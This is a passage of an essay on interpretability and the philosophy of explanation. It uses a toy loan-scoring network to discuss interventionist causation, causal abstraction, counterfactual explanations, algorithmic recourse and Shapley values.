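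Several circuits can each be sufficient for a behavior without contradicting one another. Either kidney can keep a person alive, but both filter the blood, so it would be wrong to call one of them the mechanism. Similarly, the surplus unit alone reproduces all of network A's decisions, and so do both hidden units together. Only the pair also reproduces the network's scores, so asking a more exact question can eliminate some of the candidate circuits.

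Conflicting interpretations of the same units are a more serious problem, because the researcher's tests may not show which one is right. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest would help, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an explanation. They suggest that an explanation should have to account for everything in the network and give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out. Alternatively, researchers could accept several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the model.

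Claiming to have found *the* mechanism requires much more evidence than claiming to have found a cause. Claude's change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is good evidence that a representation of Texas contributes to its answer, even though a shortcut also exists. But the experiment can't show that the path through Texas is the only one, or that the researchers have found all the features that matter.

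## Which variables should a causal explanation of a network mention?

Replacing Texas features with California features changed Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". On Woodward's interventionist account, this result helps explain the original answer because it shows how the answer would have changed if the features had been different.

Woodward set out the account in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He describes a system by variables, such as income, debt and score. One variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, or its probability, while other variables stay fixed. An explanation combines a generalization about the variables with their actual values. "The score is income minus debt", together with an income of 5 and a debt of 4, explains the score of 1. It also lets us answer what-if questions. For example, an income of 6 with the same debt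 would have given a score of 2.

### What counts as an intervention?

A change in one variable can precede a change in another without causing it, as the barometer example showed. Woodward therefore placed four conditions on interventions. The table applies them to an intervention in which an engineer forces network A's surplus unit to 3 to see how the unit affects the score.

| Condition | In network A |
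|---|---|
| The intervention causes the variable's value. | The engineer's edit sets the surplus unit to 3. |
| It overrides the variable's usual causes. | The unit stays at 3 whatever the income and debt. |
| It affects the outcome only through that variable. | The edit leaves the shortfall unit and the output unit alone. |
| It is statistically independent of causes that affect the outcome by another route. | The engineer doesn't choose which applicants to edit by their shortfall. |

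Raising an applicant's income is not an intervention on the surplus unit in this sense. If an applicant with a debt of 7 raises their income from 3 to 9, the surplus unit goes from 0 to 2, but the shortfall unit also goes from 4 to 0. The score rises by 6, from −4 to 2. Crediting the whole rise to the surplus unit would make its effect look three times as large as it is.

These conditions are hard to meet in economics or medicine, but an engineer can meet them in a network by editing one activation and leaving the rest alone. The edit changes a number in a computer's memory, so it is possible even if some philosophers are right to doubt that anyone can intervene on a mathematical function.

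It still matters which variables the engineer changes together. McDonnell, in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a system that refuses an applicant because their employment contract is too short. Because of biased training data, it would have refused them anyway for their ethnicity. Changing either the contract length or the ethnicity alone wouldn't change the decision, so a researcher who changed one variable at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Woodward's definition avoids this mistake because it lets the researcher lengthen the contract and then vary ethnicity. McDonnell recommends stating all the changes needed to turn a refusal into an approval, which is also the idea behind counterfactual explanations for individual applicants.

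### How far does a generalization hold?

Woodward requires an invariant generalization instead of a law. A generalization is invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it mentions. "The bank refuses people from that area" isn't invariant if it fails as soon as an applicant moves house. "The score is income minus debt" is invariant over the whole range of incomes and debts, and in network A it also holds beyond that range.

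In 2003, Hitchcock and Woodward defined explanatory depth in terms of invariance. One generalization is deeper than another if it holds under a wider range of interventions and so can be used to answer more what-if questions about the same system. Unificationists value a different kind of generality, which is coverage of more systems. A rule that also covers a hundred other banks may give us no more information about how this bank's network would respond to a change.

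The table compares three generalizations about network A.

| Generalization | After a change to income or debt | After an engineer forces a hidden unit | After a change to an output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score = income − debt | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Score = surplus − shortfall | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Score = each hidden unit's output times its output weight, added up | Holds | Holds | Holds |

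For example, if the engineer forces the surplus unit to 3 for the refused applicant, the score becomes 3, even though income minus debt is still 1.

Stefan Buijsman applied this idea to AI in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (2022). He argued that a generalization explains better if its variables are more abstract, its scope is broader or it is more accurate. These criteria can conflict. For example, the last generalization in the table has the broadest scope, but the first has more abstract variables and answers every question about income and debt. David Watson and Luciano Floridi treat such conflicts as trade-offs in *The Explanation Game* (2021), which combines interventionism with statistics and decision theory. They describe an idealized game in which players ask and answer questions in search of the best compromises between accuracy, simplicity and relevance, with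 further rounds at different levels of abstraction.

### Too specific or too general

Depth favors explanations that mention more of the network, while proportionality limits how much detail to include. The philosopher Stephen Yablo illustrated proportionality in 1992 with a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red patches and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet patch and she pecks. "Because the patch was scarlet" is too specific, because it suggests that she wouldn't have pecked at a crimson patch. "Because the patch was colored" is too general, because it suggests that she would have pecked at a blue one. "Because the patch was red" has the right level of detail.

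Woodward restates the idea in terms of interventions. We should describe a cause in enough detail to show which changes to it would change the effect, and leave out detail that makes no difference to the effect. In the loan example, the bank refused the applicant because the score was below 2. "Because the score was exactly 1" wrongly suggests that a score of 0.5 might have led to approval. "Because the network computed a score" is too general, since the network also computes a score for everyone the bank approves.

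Proportionality depends on which alternatives are possible. McDonnell points out that if the laboratory had only scarlet and transparent patches, all three explanations of Sophie's peck would be harmless. Similarly, if every applicant scored either 1 or 7, "exactly 1" would not mislead anyone.

An explanation can also be too fragile. McDonnell calls a cause robust if the effect would still occur in many other circumstances where the cause is present. A score below 2 is a more robust cause of refusal than a debt of 4, because it always leads to a refusal, while a debt of 4 does so only if income is below 6, which is 60% of the income range.

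In a large network, the exact value of one activation is usually too specific to explain a decision, while "the layer was active" is too general. Researchers want variables somewhere in between and need a way to check that the network has them.

### One interchange, step by step

Causal abstraction provides such a check. The researcher starts with a high-level model, a simple algorithm whose variables people can understand. Here are two candidates for network A:

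- The two-part model computes the surplus and the shortfall separately, then subtracts one from the other.
- The gap model computes a single number, income minus debt, and uses it as the score.

Both give the correct score for every applicant, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Next, the researcher specifies an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable to a part of the network. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), matching intervention effects don't by themselves show where the network represents a variable. In the two-part model, the obvious alignment assigns each variable to the unit of the same name. Suppose someone aligns the gap model's only variable with the surplus unit.

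The researcher then performs an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, called the base, but give one part the value it would have had on another input, called the source. They make the same swap in the high-level model and compare the results.

Suppose the base applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 7, and the source applicant has an income of 9 and a debt of 2. For the base applicant, the surplus unit is 0 and the shortfall unit is 4. Replacing the base's surplus value with the source's value of 7 gives the network a score of 7 − 4 = 3. The two-part model also predicts 3. The gap model fails because it predicts 7, the source applicant's gap.

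Finally, the researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Over all pairs of applicants in the range, the two-part model has an accuracy of 100% and the gap model 25%. But if we compare only the bank's decisions, the gap model's accuracy is 91%, because the two models often predict different scores that are on the same side of 2. So when the output has only two possible values, a high-level model can have high accuracy even if it is badly aligned with the network.

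The gap model does much better with another alignment. A variable can correspond to a direction in the space of several units' activations, rather than to a single unit. Suppose we describe network A's hidden layer by the difference and the sum of its two units, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them. If we align the gap with the difference, and swap the difference while leaving the sum alone, the gap model's accuracy is also 100%.

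This test confirms that the difference controls the score, but it does so by putting the network in a state that no applicant could produce. The same swap as before changes the difference to 7 and leaves the sum at 4, so the surplus unit must output 5.5 and the shortfall unit −1.5, but a ReLU unit's output is never negative.

Network A therefore has two perfect abstractions under different alignments. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that there can be several alignments between one network and one high-level model.

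### Price tags in Alpaca

For large networks, researchers let an algorithm search for the alignment. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes the interchange interventions match as often as possible. Early studies of causal abstraction covered only small networks trained for particular tasks. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

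Alpaca had to answer "yes" if a price lay between two limits and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. The researchers tested four high-level models, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

| High-level model | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check whether the price is above the lower limit, then use the result to decide | 90% |
| Check the lower and upper limits separately, then combine the results | 86% |
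| Compare the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the interval | 70% |
| Treat the two limits as a single interval and check whether it contains the price | 72% |

For example, if the limits are $1.30 and $8.55 and the price is $9.50, the answer is "no" because the price is above the upper limit. If Alpaca represents "below the upper limit" as a separate variable, copying its value from a question with a low enough price should change the answer to "yes". Random rotations gave the two models that check limits an accuracy of about 50%, and the other two about 60%. The results therefore clearly favor the models that check limits. These two are compatible, because one represents an extra step of the other.

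Wu and colleagues also tested whether the alignments were invariant. An alignment learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 was just as accurate with limits of $2.51 and $5.51, at about 95%. Accuracy was 83% both when they added irrelevant text to the prompt and when they replaced "yes" and "no" with "True" and "False". In an untrained model, the search for an alignment reached 69% accuracy, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. The untrained model's accuracy fell to zero in the same tests of invariance.

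The researchers acknowledged that even 100% accuracy wouldn't show that a high-level model was the only correct one. Later work has raised the more serious worry that a perfect score may not show that the model is correct at all.

### When the test is too easy

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an alignment can be any reversible function, however complicated, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, is large enough to accommodate the algorithm, loses no information about its input between layers, and can produce every output from each layer. It also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are. In experiments, complex alignments reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Researchers could allow only linear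 alignments, such as rotations, but this assumes that networks represent the relevant variables linearly. They could also weigh an alignment's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has a principled way to do so. Sutter and colleagues also recommend testing alignments on new inputs. When they tested a learned alignment on people's names that weren't in its training data, it failed.

Restricting alignments to linear ones doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear alignment can combine two unrelated directions in a network. One direction distinguishes the inputs, and the other changes the output when someone moves the activations along it. Together, they look like a single variable that the network uses.

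Suppose we add a third hidden unit to Network A that outputs 2 for postcodes starting with 7 and 0 for others, and give it an output weight of 0. The network now records the postcode but never uses it. We then define a "postcode variable" as the sum of this unit and the surplus unit, and keep the difference between the two units fixed when we swap the variable's value. Two applicants both have an income of 5 and a debt of 4, but only the second has a postcode starting with 7. The sum is 1 for the first applicant and 3 for the second. If we copy the 3 into the first applicant's run and keep the difference at 1, the surplus unit rises from 1 to 2 and the postcode unit from 0 to 1. The score then rises from 1 to 2, and the bank approves the loan. The decision changed because the swap changed the surplus unit, although it looks as if the postcode was responsible.

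The 2026 study found the same effect in trained models. It used a deliberately absurd high-level model in which sentences about a man take a singular verb ("is") and sentences about a woman take a plural one ("are"). No competent language model follows this rule, but a linear alignment made the small model Pythia-1b appear to follow it.

Addition is a less obvious case. People often add 27 and 64 by carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens, and a published benchmark treated this "carry" variable as a plausible part of how Llama 3.1 8B adds. Copying the variable's value from 18 + 11, which involves no carrying, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't find such a variable, but an alignment that also stretched two of the rotated dimensions could. However, removing those two dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%.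 The same kind of alignment could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, although carrying a 1 to the tens always adds exactly 10. The removal test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, but together these results strongly suggest that the model doesn't add by using the variable the search found.

Woodward's third condition helps identify the mistake because it requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the variable in question. The swap fails this condition as an intervention on the postcode because it also changes the surplus unit directly. It meets the condition as an intervention on the sum of the two units, but calling that sum "postcode" is wrong. A correct experiment on a badly chosen variable can therefore produce a false explanation.

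### Does implementing an algorithm explain the behavior?

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before language models existed, when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between the system's states and the computation's states is enough, then almost any physical system carries out almost every computation.

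In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose that a system implements a computation if we can redescribe and group its variables to obtain a high-level causal model that responds to interventions as the system does. They regard computational explanation as a kind of interventionist explanation, in which the computation supplies the variables.

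Their main example is a task psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues trained a neural network on this task. They couldn't match the algorithm's variables to groups of individual units, but they could after rotating the space of the units' activations.

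Which redescriptions to permit is contentious. A circuit might check whether the first pair matches and separately compute the final answer from all four objects at once, without ever checking the second pair on its own. Anyone who knows the final answer and whether the first pair matches can still work out whether the second pair does. With a suitable redescription, this circuit therefore also implements the natural algorithm, but changing the variable for the first pair then requires replacing two of the circuit's functions instead of setting one value.

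Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence, and even the theorem that almost any algorithm fits. They argue that a purely interventionist account gives no reason to object, because even a contrived alignment gives correct answers to what-if questions and allows perfect control. Such an alignment may still lack explanatory value. They say it is hard to see what more an explanation could provide if someone wanted to explain only one precisely defined behavior of one network at one time. But researchers usually want to know how a network will behave on new inputs or after more training. An explanation is more likely to help them predict this if its variables are ones the network relies on.

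This reply makes invariance across inputs the main test of a good explanation. It seems right for the postcode example, where the variable we defined would not help predict real decisions. But it is less satisfying for an auditor who already knows every decision a network makes and wants to know how it makes them. Networks A and B make the same decisions on every possible application, so predicting new decisions correctly can't show which description of their internals is correct.

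Some evidence suggests that variables found by causal abstraction help with new inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used these variables to predict whether a model would answer correctly in unfamiliar situations, such as a price-tag question with lira instead of dollars. They copied the relevant variable from the new question into questions the model had already answered correctly, and checked whether this reproduced the model's answer to the new question. If it did, they predicted that the answer was right. Across five tasks, this method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84% on a standard measure of how well predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. Every task used a high-level model that other researchers had already proposed and checked, so the study doesn't test whether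 the method works when nobody knows which variables to look for.

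## Why this decision rather than another?

An engineer who intervenes on a network can answer thousands of what-if questions about it. A refused loan applicant is asking only why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it. The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that answering this kind of question requires citing a cause that made the difference between the two outcomes.

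Lipton's difference condition compares the case we want to explain with a case that turned out differently. The explanation must cite a cause that is present in the first case and has no counterpart in the second. Untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis if Jones never had syphilis, but not if both men had it. It doesn't matter that most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, which was the difficulty for Hempel.

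The right answer therefore depends on the contrast. Suppose the bank's network decides small applications and a human reviewer decides every application for more than 100,000 euros.

| Person | Income | Debt | Amount requested (euros) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our applicant | 5 | 4 | 20,000 | refusal |
| Approved neighbor | 5 | 2 | 20,000 | approval |
| Reviewed neighbor | 5 | 4 | 150,000 | human review |

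The bank refused our applicant rather than approving the loan because the applicant's debt is twice the approved neighbor's. The size of the request is irrelevant here, since both asked for the same amount. But the bank refused the applicant rather than sending the case to a reviewer because the request was small. Debt is irrelevant to that contrast, since the reviewed neighbor owes just as much.

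A complete derivation of the refusal would include the debt, the request and every weight without distinguishing between them. Lipton compares this to a full deductive explanation of why a car is belching black smoke. Many of the causes in that explanation also keep the engine running, so removing one might only stop the car. The driver needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

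The condition is less clear when two cases differ in several ways. An applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 5 would get a loan. Our applicant's lower income explains the different outcome, but their lower debt worked in their favor. Lipton leaves open what an explanation should include when some differences favor approval and others favor refusal.

He also thinks that the neighbor is usually a substitute for the same applicant in a world where the bank approved the loan. We would prefer to compare the applicant with that counterpart, but nobody can observe such a world. With a network, however, anyone with access can run the application again with a different amount of debt. But the bank could have approved the loan for many reasons, and without a neighbor for comparison, we need another way to choose among them.

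### The nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed choosing the smallest change that leads to the desired outcome. A counterfactual explanation, as they define it, states the values that led to a score and other values that would have led to a different score, with everything else held constant. To find one, they minimize

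λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original application, x′ is the altered one, f is the network, y′ is the desired score and d measures the distance between the applications. The first term penalizes missing the desired score, and the second penalizes large changes. The search uses a form of gradient descent that adjusts the input instead of the weights. It then increases λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. Because a search can get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighborhood, they run it from several random starting points.

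Our applicant has a score of 1 and needs a score of 2. If the distance is the total change in income and debt, the best score for λ of at least 0.5 is 2 − 1/(2λ). That is 1.5 for λ = 1, 1.95 for λ = 10 and 1.995 for λ = 100. The score approaches 2 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the search should aim slightly above 2. The table shows four changes that would lead to approval.

| Change | New score | Total change | Euclidean distance |
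|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut debt by 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise income by 0.5 and cut debt by 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Raise income to 10 and cut debt to 0 | 10 | 9 | 6.40 |

The first three tie on total change, as does every other way of dividing a change of 1 between income and debt. Changing each by 0.5 gives the smallest Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

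Wachter and colleagues recommend total change because it tends to alter few features, but they first divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies among people in the data. If applicants are spread evenly over the range, this deviation is 2.5 for both income and debt, and the tie remains. If the deviation were only 1 for debt, cutting debt by 1 would count as a change of 1, and raising income by 1 as a change of 0.4. The nearest counterfactual would then mention only income, although nothing about the network or the applicant had changed. All the counterfactuals would still be true, and the distance would only determine which one the applicant is given.

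A bad choice of distance can produce absurd results. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for the closest input values that would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, squared Euclidean distance led to a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a relatively large change in grade average added little to the distance. Adjusting for the difference in range gave 3.5 and 33.1.

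### Ties and impossible changes

The usual way to handle ties is to give people several different counterfactuals. This helps, but even a varied list can omit something important. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which shows that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, so a white student could not have learned this from their own explanation. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn against treating a feature's absence from an explanation as evidence that it was irrelevant.

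Some counterfactuals are true of the network but useless to the person, such as "if you were ten years younger". Researchers deal with these by adding requirements to the search, and Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) describe two common ones in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. Actionability excludes changes to features that people can't alter, such as age, and plausibility requires the altered case to resemble real data. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains the network itself to have plausible and actionable counterfactuals. That network might be better for future applicants, but it wouldn't explain the old network's refusals.

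Plausibility is also the main reply to the objection that counterfactuals are just adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. One well-known algorithm for attacking image classifiers looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". The altered images often look the same as the originals to a person. Wachter and colleagues suggest preferring changes to a few variables and requiring that the result could be a real image, but in 2017 they thought image counterfactuals needed more research before anyone could rely on them.

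These requirements make counterfactuals more useful to applicants, but they can hide facts from an auditor. An auditor may need to know that changing a few pixels would have changed the network's label. A search that never changes age also can't reveal that age made the difference. An explanation doesn't have to be actionable. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which compares explanations for smart homes, includes a scene where nobody could change any of the relevant conditions, and there the counterfactual explanation differed from the ordinary causal one only in wording.

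### When the bank retrains its network

Suppose the applicant spends a year raising their income to 6. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its network, and the new one requires a surplus of 2.5, so the bank refuses the loan again. The original counterfactual is still true of the old network, but the applicant took it as a promise about the future.

Models can also disagree without retraining, because a bank often has several equally accurate networks to choose from. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measured how much this matters using 24 linear models of German credit data, with a limit on how far each rejected applicant could change. When only one model had to approve, 92.5% of applicants on average had a successful change within 2 standardized units. For 64.4%, every model had some successful change within that limit, but a single change worked for all 24 models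 for only 57.2%. With a limit of 5 units, the paper's algorithm found such a shared change for 99.7%, so applicants can often overcome the disagreement if they can change more.

Researchers call advice robust if it is likely to still work after the model changes. For example, the bank could advise our applicant to aim for a surplus of 3. This would be safer advice but a worse explanation of the refusal, because it suggests that a surplus of 2 would not have been enough.

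Ganesh and colleagues found another drawback of durable advice. In 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, they trained a model, generated advice for the people it rejected, retrained on new data and checked how often the advice still worked. In most settings, more durable advice went with larger differences between demographic groups in the burden of getting a favorable decision. They attribute this to durable advice pushing people toward regions where favorable examples dominate, since those regions usually reflect the majority's behavior.

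One proposal is for the bank to share the burden by training several new models and choosing one under which its earlier advice still works. If the advice would work with 60% of possible models, the chance that at least one of three independently chosen models approves the applicant is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But the bank has to use the same model for everyone, and one person's advice may work under a model where another's fails. In the experiments, choosing among models helped most when the advice's initial success rate was moderate.

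### Advice needs a model of the applicant's world

Even if the network never changes, a true counterfactual can be bad advice. The counterfactual "with an income of 6 and a debt of 4, the bank would have approved" holds debt constant. If the applicant can earn another 10,000 euros only by borrowing 5,000 for a car, their score will rise only to 1.5, and the bank will refuse again. With the car loan, they would need to raise their income by 15,000 for approval.

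Advice on how to get a better decision is called algorithmic recourse. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) criticizes earlier methods for treating features as if people could change each one independently. We can change the network's inputs independently because they are just numbers in an application. Changing the applicant's life means intervening on a different system, so good advice needs a causal model of that system too.

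The 2022 survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes a recourse method that looks for the smallest set of causal interventions. The method works out their effects in three steps, which we can follow for our applicant. Suppose people use half of any extra income to pay off debt, so that debt = 7 − 0.5 × income + u, where u stands for individual circumstances.

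1. Abduction infers the applicant's circumstances from the known facts. An income of 5 and a debt of 4 give u = −0.5.
2. Action sets income to a new value, say 5.67.
3. Prediction calculates the consequences. Debt falls to about 3.67, the score is 2 and the bank approves.

The applicant therefore needs to earn about 6,700 euros more, not 10,000. But if the bank used this equation for the applicant who has to buy a car, its advice would fail. The survey reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, which is rarely available. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* instead proposes ways to find advice that probably works. One of its two approaches estimates how an intervention affects people similar to the applicant.

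### Do people find near counterfactuals helpful?

Raising income by 10,000 euros and cutting debt by 10,000 are the same distance from an applicant's current finances if distance means total change, but one may be much harder for a particular person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied how people judge such options by taking 41 participants through realistic credit applications over two days. It proposes replacing a single distance measure with a model of each user's preferences.

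*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard metrics with ratings from 167 people, who judged 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Metrics such as the number of changed features correlated only weakly with the ratings, and the correlations varied between datasets. Combining metrics didn't reliably help. With at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so it may have missed moderate ones. The participants also weren't deciding how to respond to decisions that affected them, which is when a small change should matter most.

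### Counterfactuals from language models

A language model can also describe in words what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such descriptions on tasks small enough to check completely. In one task, seven models predicted from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's predictions for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse any prediction. They then asked each model for a counterfactual and tested it in a new conversation.

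When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, 97% of the answers on the income task reversed the prediction, but many changed far more than necessary. Across this task and two others, on house prices and heart disease, only 2.9% of answers matched a nearest counterfactual. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. This is like telling our applicant that the bank would have approved an application with an income of 10 and no debt. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, exact matches rose to 14.9%, but only 36% of the answers on the income task still reversed the prediction.

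The models' predictions were mostly stable, and the reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, so neither unstable predictions nor mistakes in comparing distances explain the failures. In a sample of 30 reasoning traces, one model never tried to predict its own response to the altered case. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report more optimistic results. They asked ten open models, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, to edit texts so that the models' own classifications of them would change. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, whereas Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. The tasks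 may explain the difference. A model can often change its classification of a film review by replacing a word such as "terrible", and nobody can search all possible texts to check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Larger models may therefore be better at making effective edits even if they cannot predict exactly where their own decisions change.

Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking models to identify the reasons for a classification before editing the text made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but less likely to reverse the classification. People who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones.

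### What a true counterfactual explains

"With an income of 6, the bank would have approved" is true, and it explains why the bank refused our applicant's loan rather than approving it. It answers one of the what-if questions that Woodward's account requires an explanation to answer, and checking it doesn't require looking inside the network. If it is also a nearest counterfactual, no smaller change would have been enough. An income of 10 and no debt would also have led to approval, but the applicant learns almost nothing from this about where the limit lies.

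But a single counterfactual doesn't reveal the rule. The applicant might conclude that the bank requires an income of at least 6 and ignores debt. A second counterfactual, "if your debt had been 3, the bank would have approved your application," would correct this mistake. With enough counterfactuals, the applicant could work out that the bank subtracts debt from income.

Counterfactuals about income and debt still can't distinguish network A from network B, so we have to look for a contrast inside the network. Suppose we ask why our applicant scored 1 rather than −4, the score of the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 7. For both networks, the answer in terms of inputs is that our applicant earns more and owes less. Inside network A, the surplus unit was active instead of the shortfall unit. Inside network B, the same hidden unit was active for both applicants, with a value of 11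 for ours and 6 for the other.

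## Do Shapley values state causes or only statistical relevance?

A counterfactual describes one change that would have led to the refused applicant's approval. Feature attribution methods instead give every input a number for its share in the output, such as +1 for income and −3 for debt. The best-known attributions are Shapley values, and researchers disagree about whether they describe causes or only correlations. Salmon's statistical-relevance account is a useful comparison because it was an attempt to explain events with probabilities alone.

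### Salmon's statistical-relevance model

A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B in a population A if P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A). To explain why a member of the population has B, Salmon gives the probability of B in the whole population, divides the population into groups, gives the probability of B in each, and says which group the member belongs to. The groups must form a homogeneous partition, which means that their probabilities differ and no further factor would split a group into parts with different probabilities.

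Dividing the bank's applicants by income alone doesn't give a homogeneous partition. The bank refuses 70% of applicants with an income of 5, but within that group it refuses everyone with a debt above 3 and nobody else. Dividing applicants by whether their surplus is at least 2 does give one, because the bank refuses everyone with a surplus below 2 and nobody else.

If people in one area usually have heavy debts, their postcode is statistically relevant to refusal. But once we know an applicant's income and debt, the postcode makes no difference to the probability of refusal. Philosophers say that income and debt "screen off" the postcode from refusal, just as air pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm.

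Salmon's account also covers unlikely outcomes because he didn't require a high probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of all strep patients recover quickly, but only 10% of untreated patients with a resistant strain do. If one of these untreated patients recovers quickly, the 10% figure is still part of the explanation, and the same information explains why another such patient doesn't. Salmon accepted this consequence, though he knew many would find it odd. If a process is truly random, there is nothing more to know about either outcome. A language model that draws its next word at random is a similar case, if we ignore how the computer makes the draw.

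The account's main weakness is that different causal structures can have the same statistics. For example, B screens off A from C whether A causes B and B causes C, or B causes both A and C. The account still attracts interest, and Räz has proved a theorem connecting it with deep learning.

### Which group does the applicant belong to?

The bank refuses 68% of all applicants, 70% of those with our applicant's income, 60% of those with the same debt, and 100% of those with both. The problem of choosing among such groups is called the reference-class problem. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) discusses a court case in which a smuggler's sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried on eight trips. The court knew the amount for only the last trip. Analysts estimated the rest from the amounts carried by 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught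 at the same airport, but they could have used smugglers of every nationality or at every airport.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Narrowness and reliability conflict, because narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the person in question. Salmon instead recommended the broadest homogeneous class, which takes account of every relevant factor and no irrelevant ones. But finding it requires enough data to tell which factors are relevant. Buchholz argues that deep networks can sometimes overcome the reference class problem for predictions, because they can use many features of each case and still predict new cases well.

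Anyone with access to a network can compute its output for one exact input, but the problem still arises when we ask what to compare that output with.

### Dividing up a score

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In machine learning, the members are features, and the earnings v(S) are the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set S. With n features, feature i receives

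φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. The last bracket is what the feature adds to that set. The weights make the result an average over all the orders in which we could introduce the features.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, list four properties that only this formula satisfies together:

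- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same value.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Suppose we compare our applicant with a baseline applicant who has an income of 4, a debt of 1 and therefore a score of 3. A missing feature takes the baseline applicant's value.

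| Order of introduction | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 3 to 4: +1 | 4 to 1: −3 |
| Debt, then income | 0 to 1: +1 | 3 to 0: −3 |
| Average | +1 | −3 |

The total is −2, the difference between scores of 1 and 3. Networks A and B have the same attributions because they give the same score in every row.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that a set of Shapley values can answer the contrastive question of why the model gave this output rather than the baseline's, so a different baseline gives a different answer. Compared with the average applicant, who has an income of 5 and a debt of 5, our applicant gets 0 for income and +1 for debt. The debt now counts in the applicant's favor, although the bank refused the loan. Both attributions are correct, but the applicant needs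 to know which comparison the bank made.

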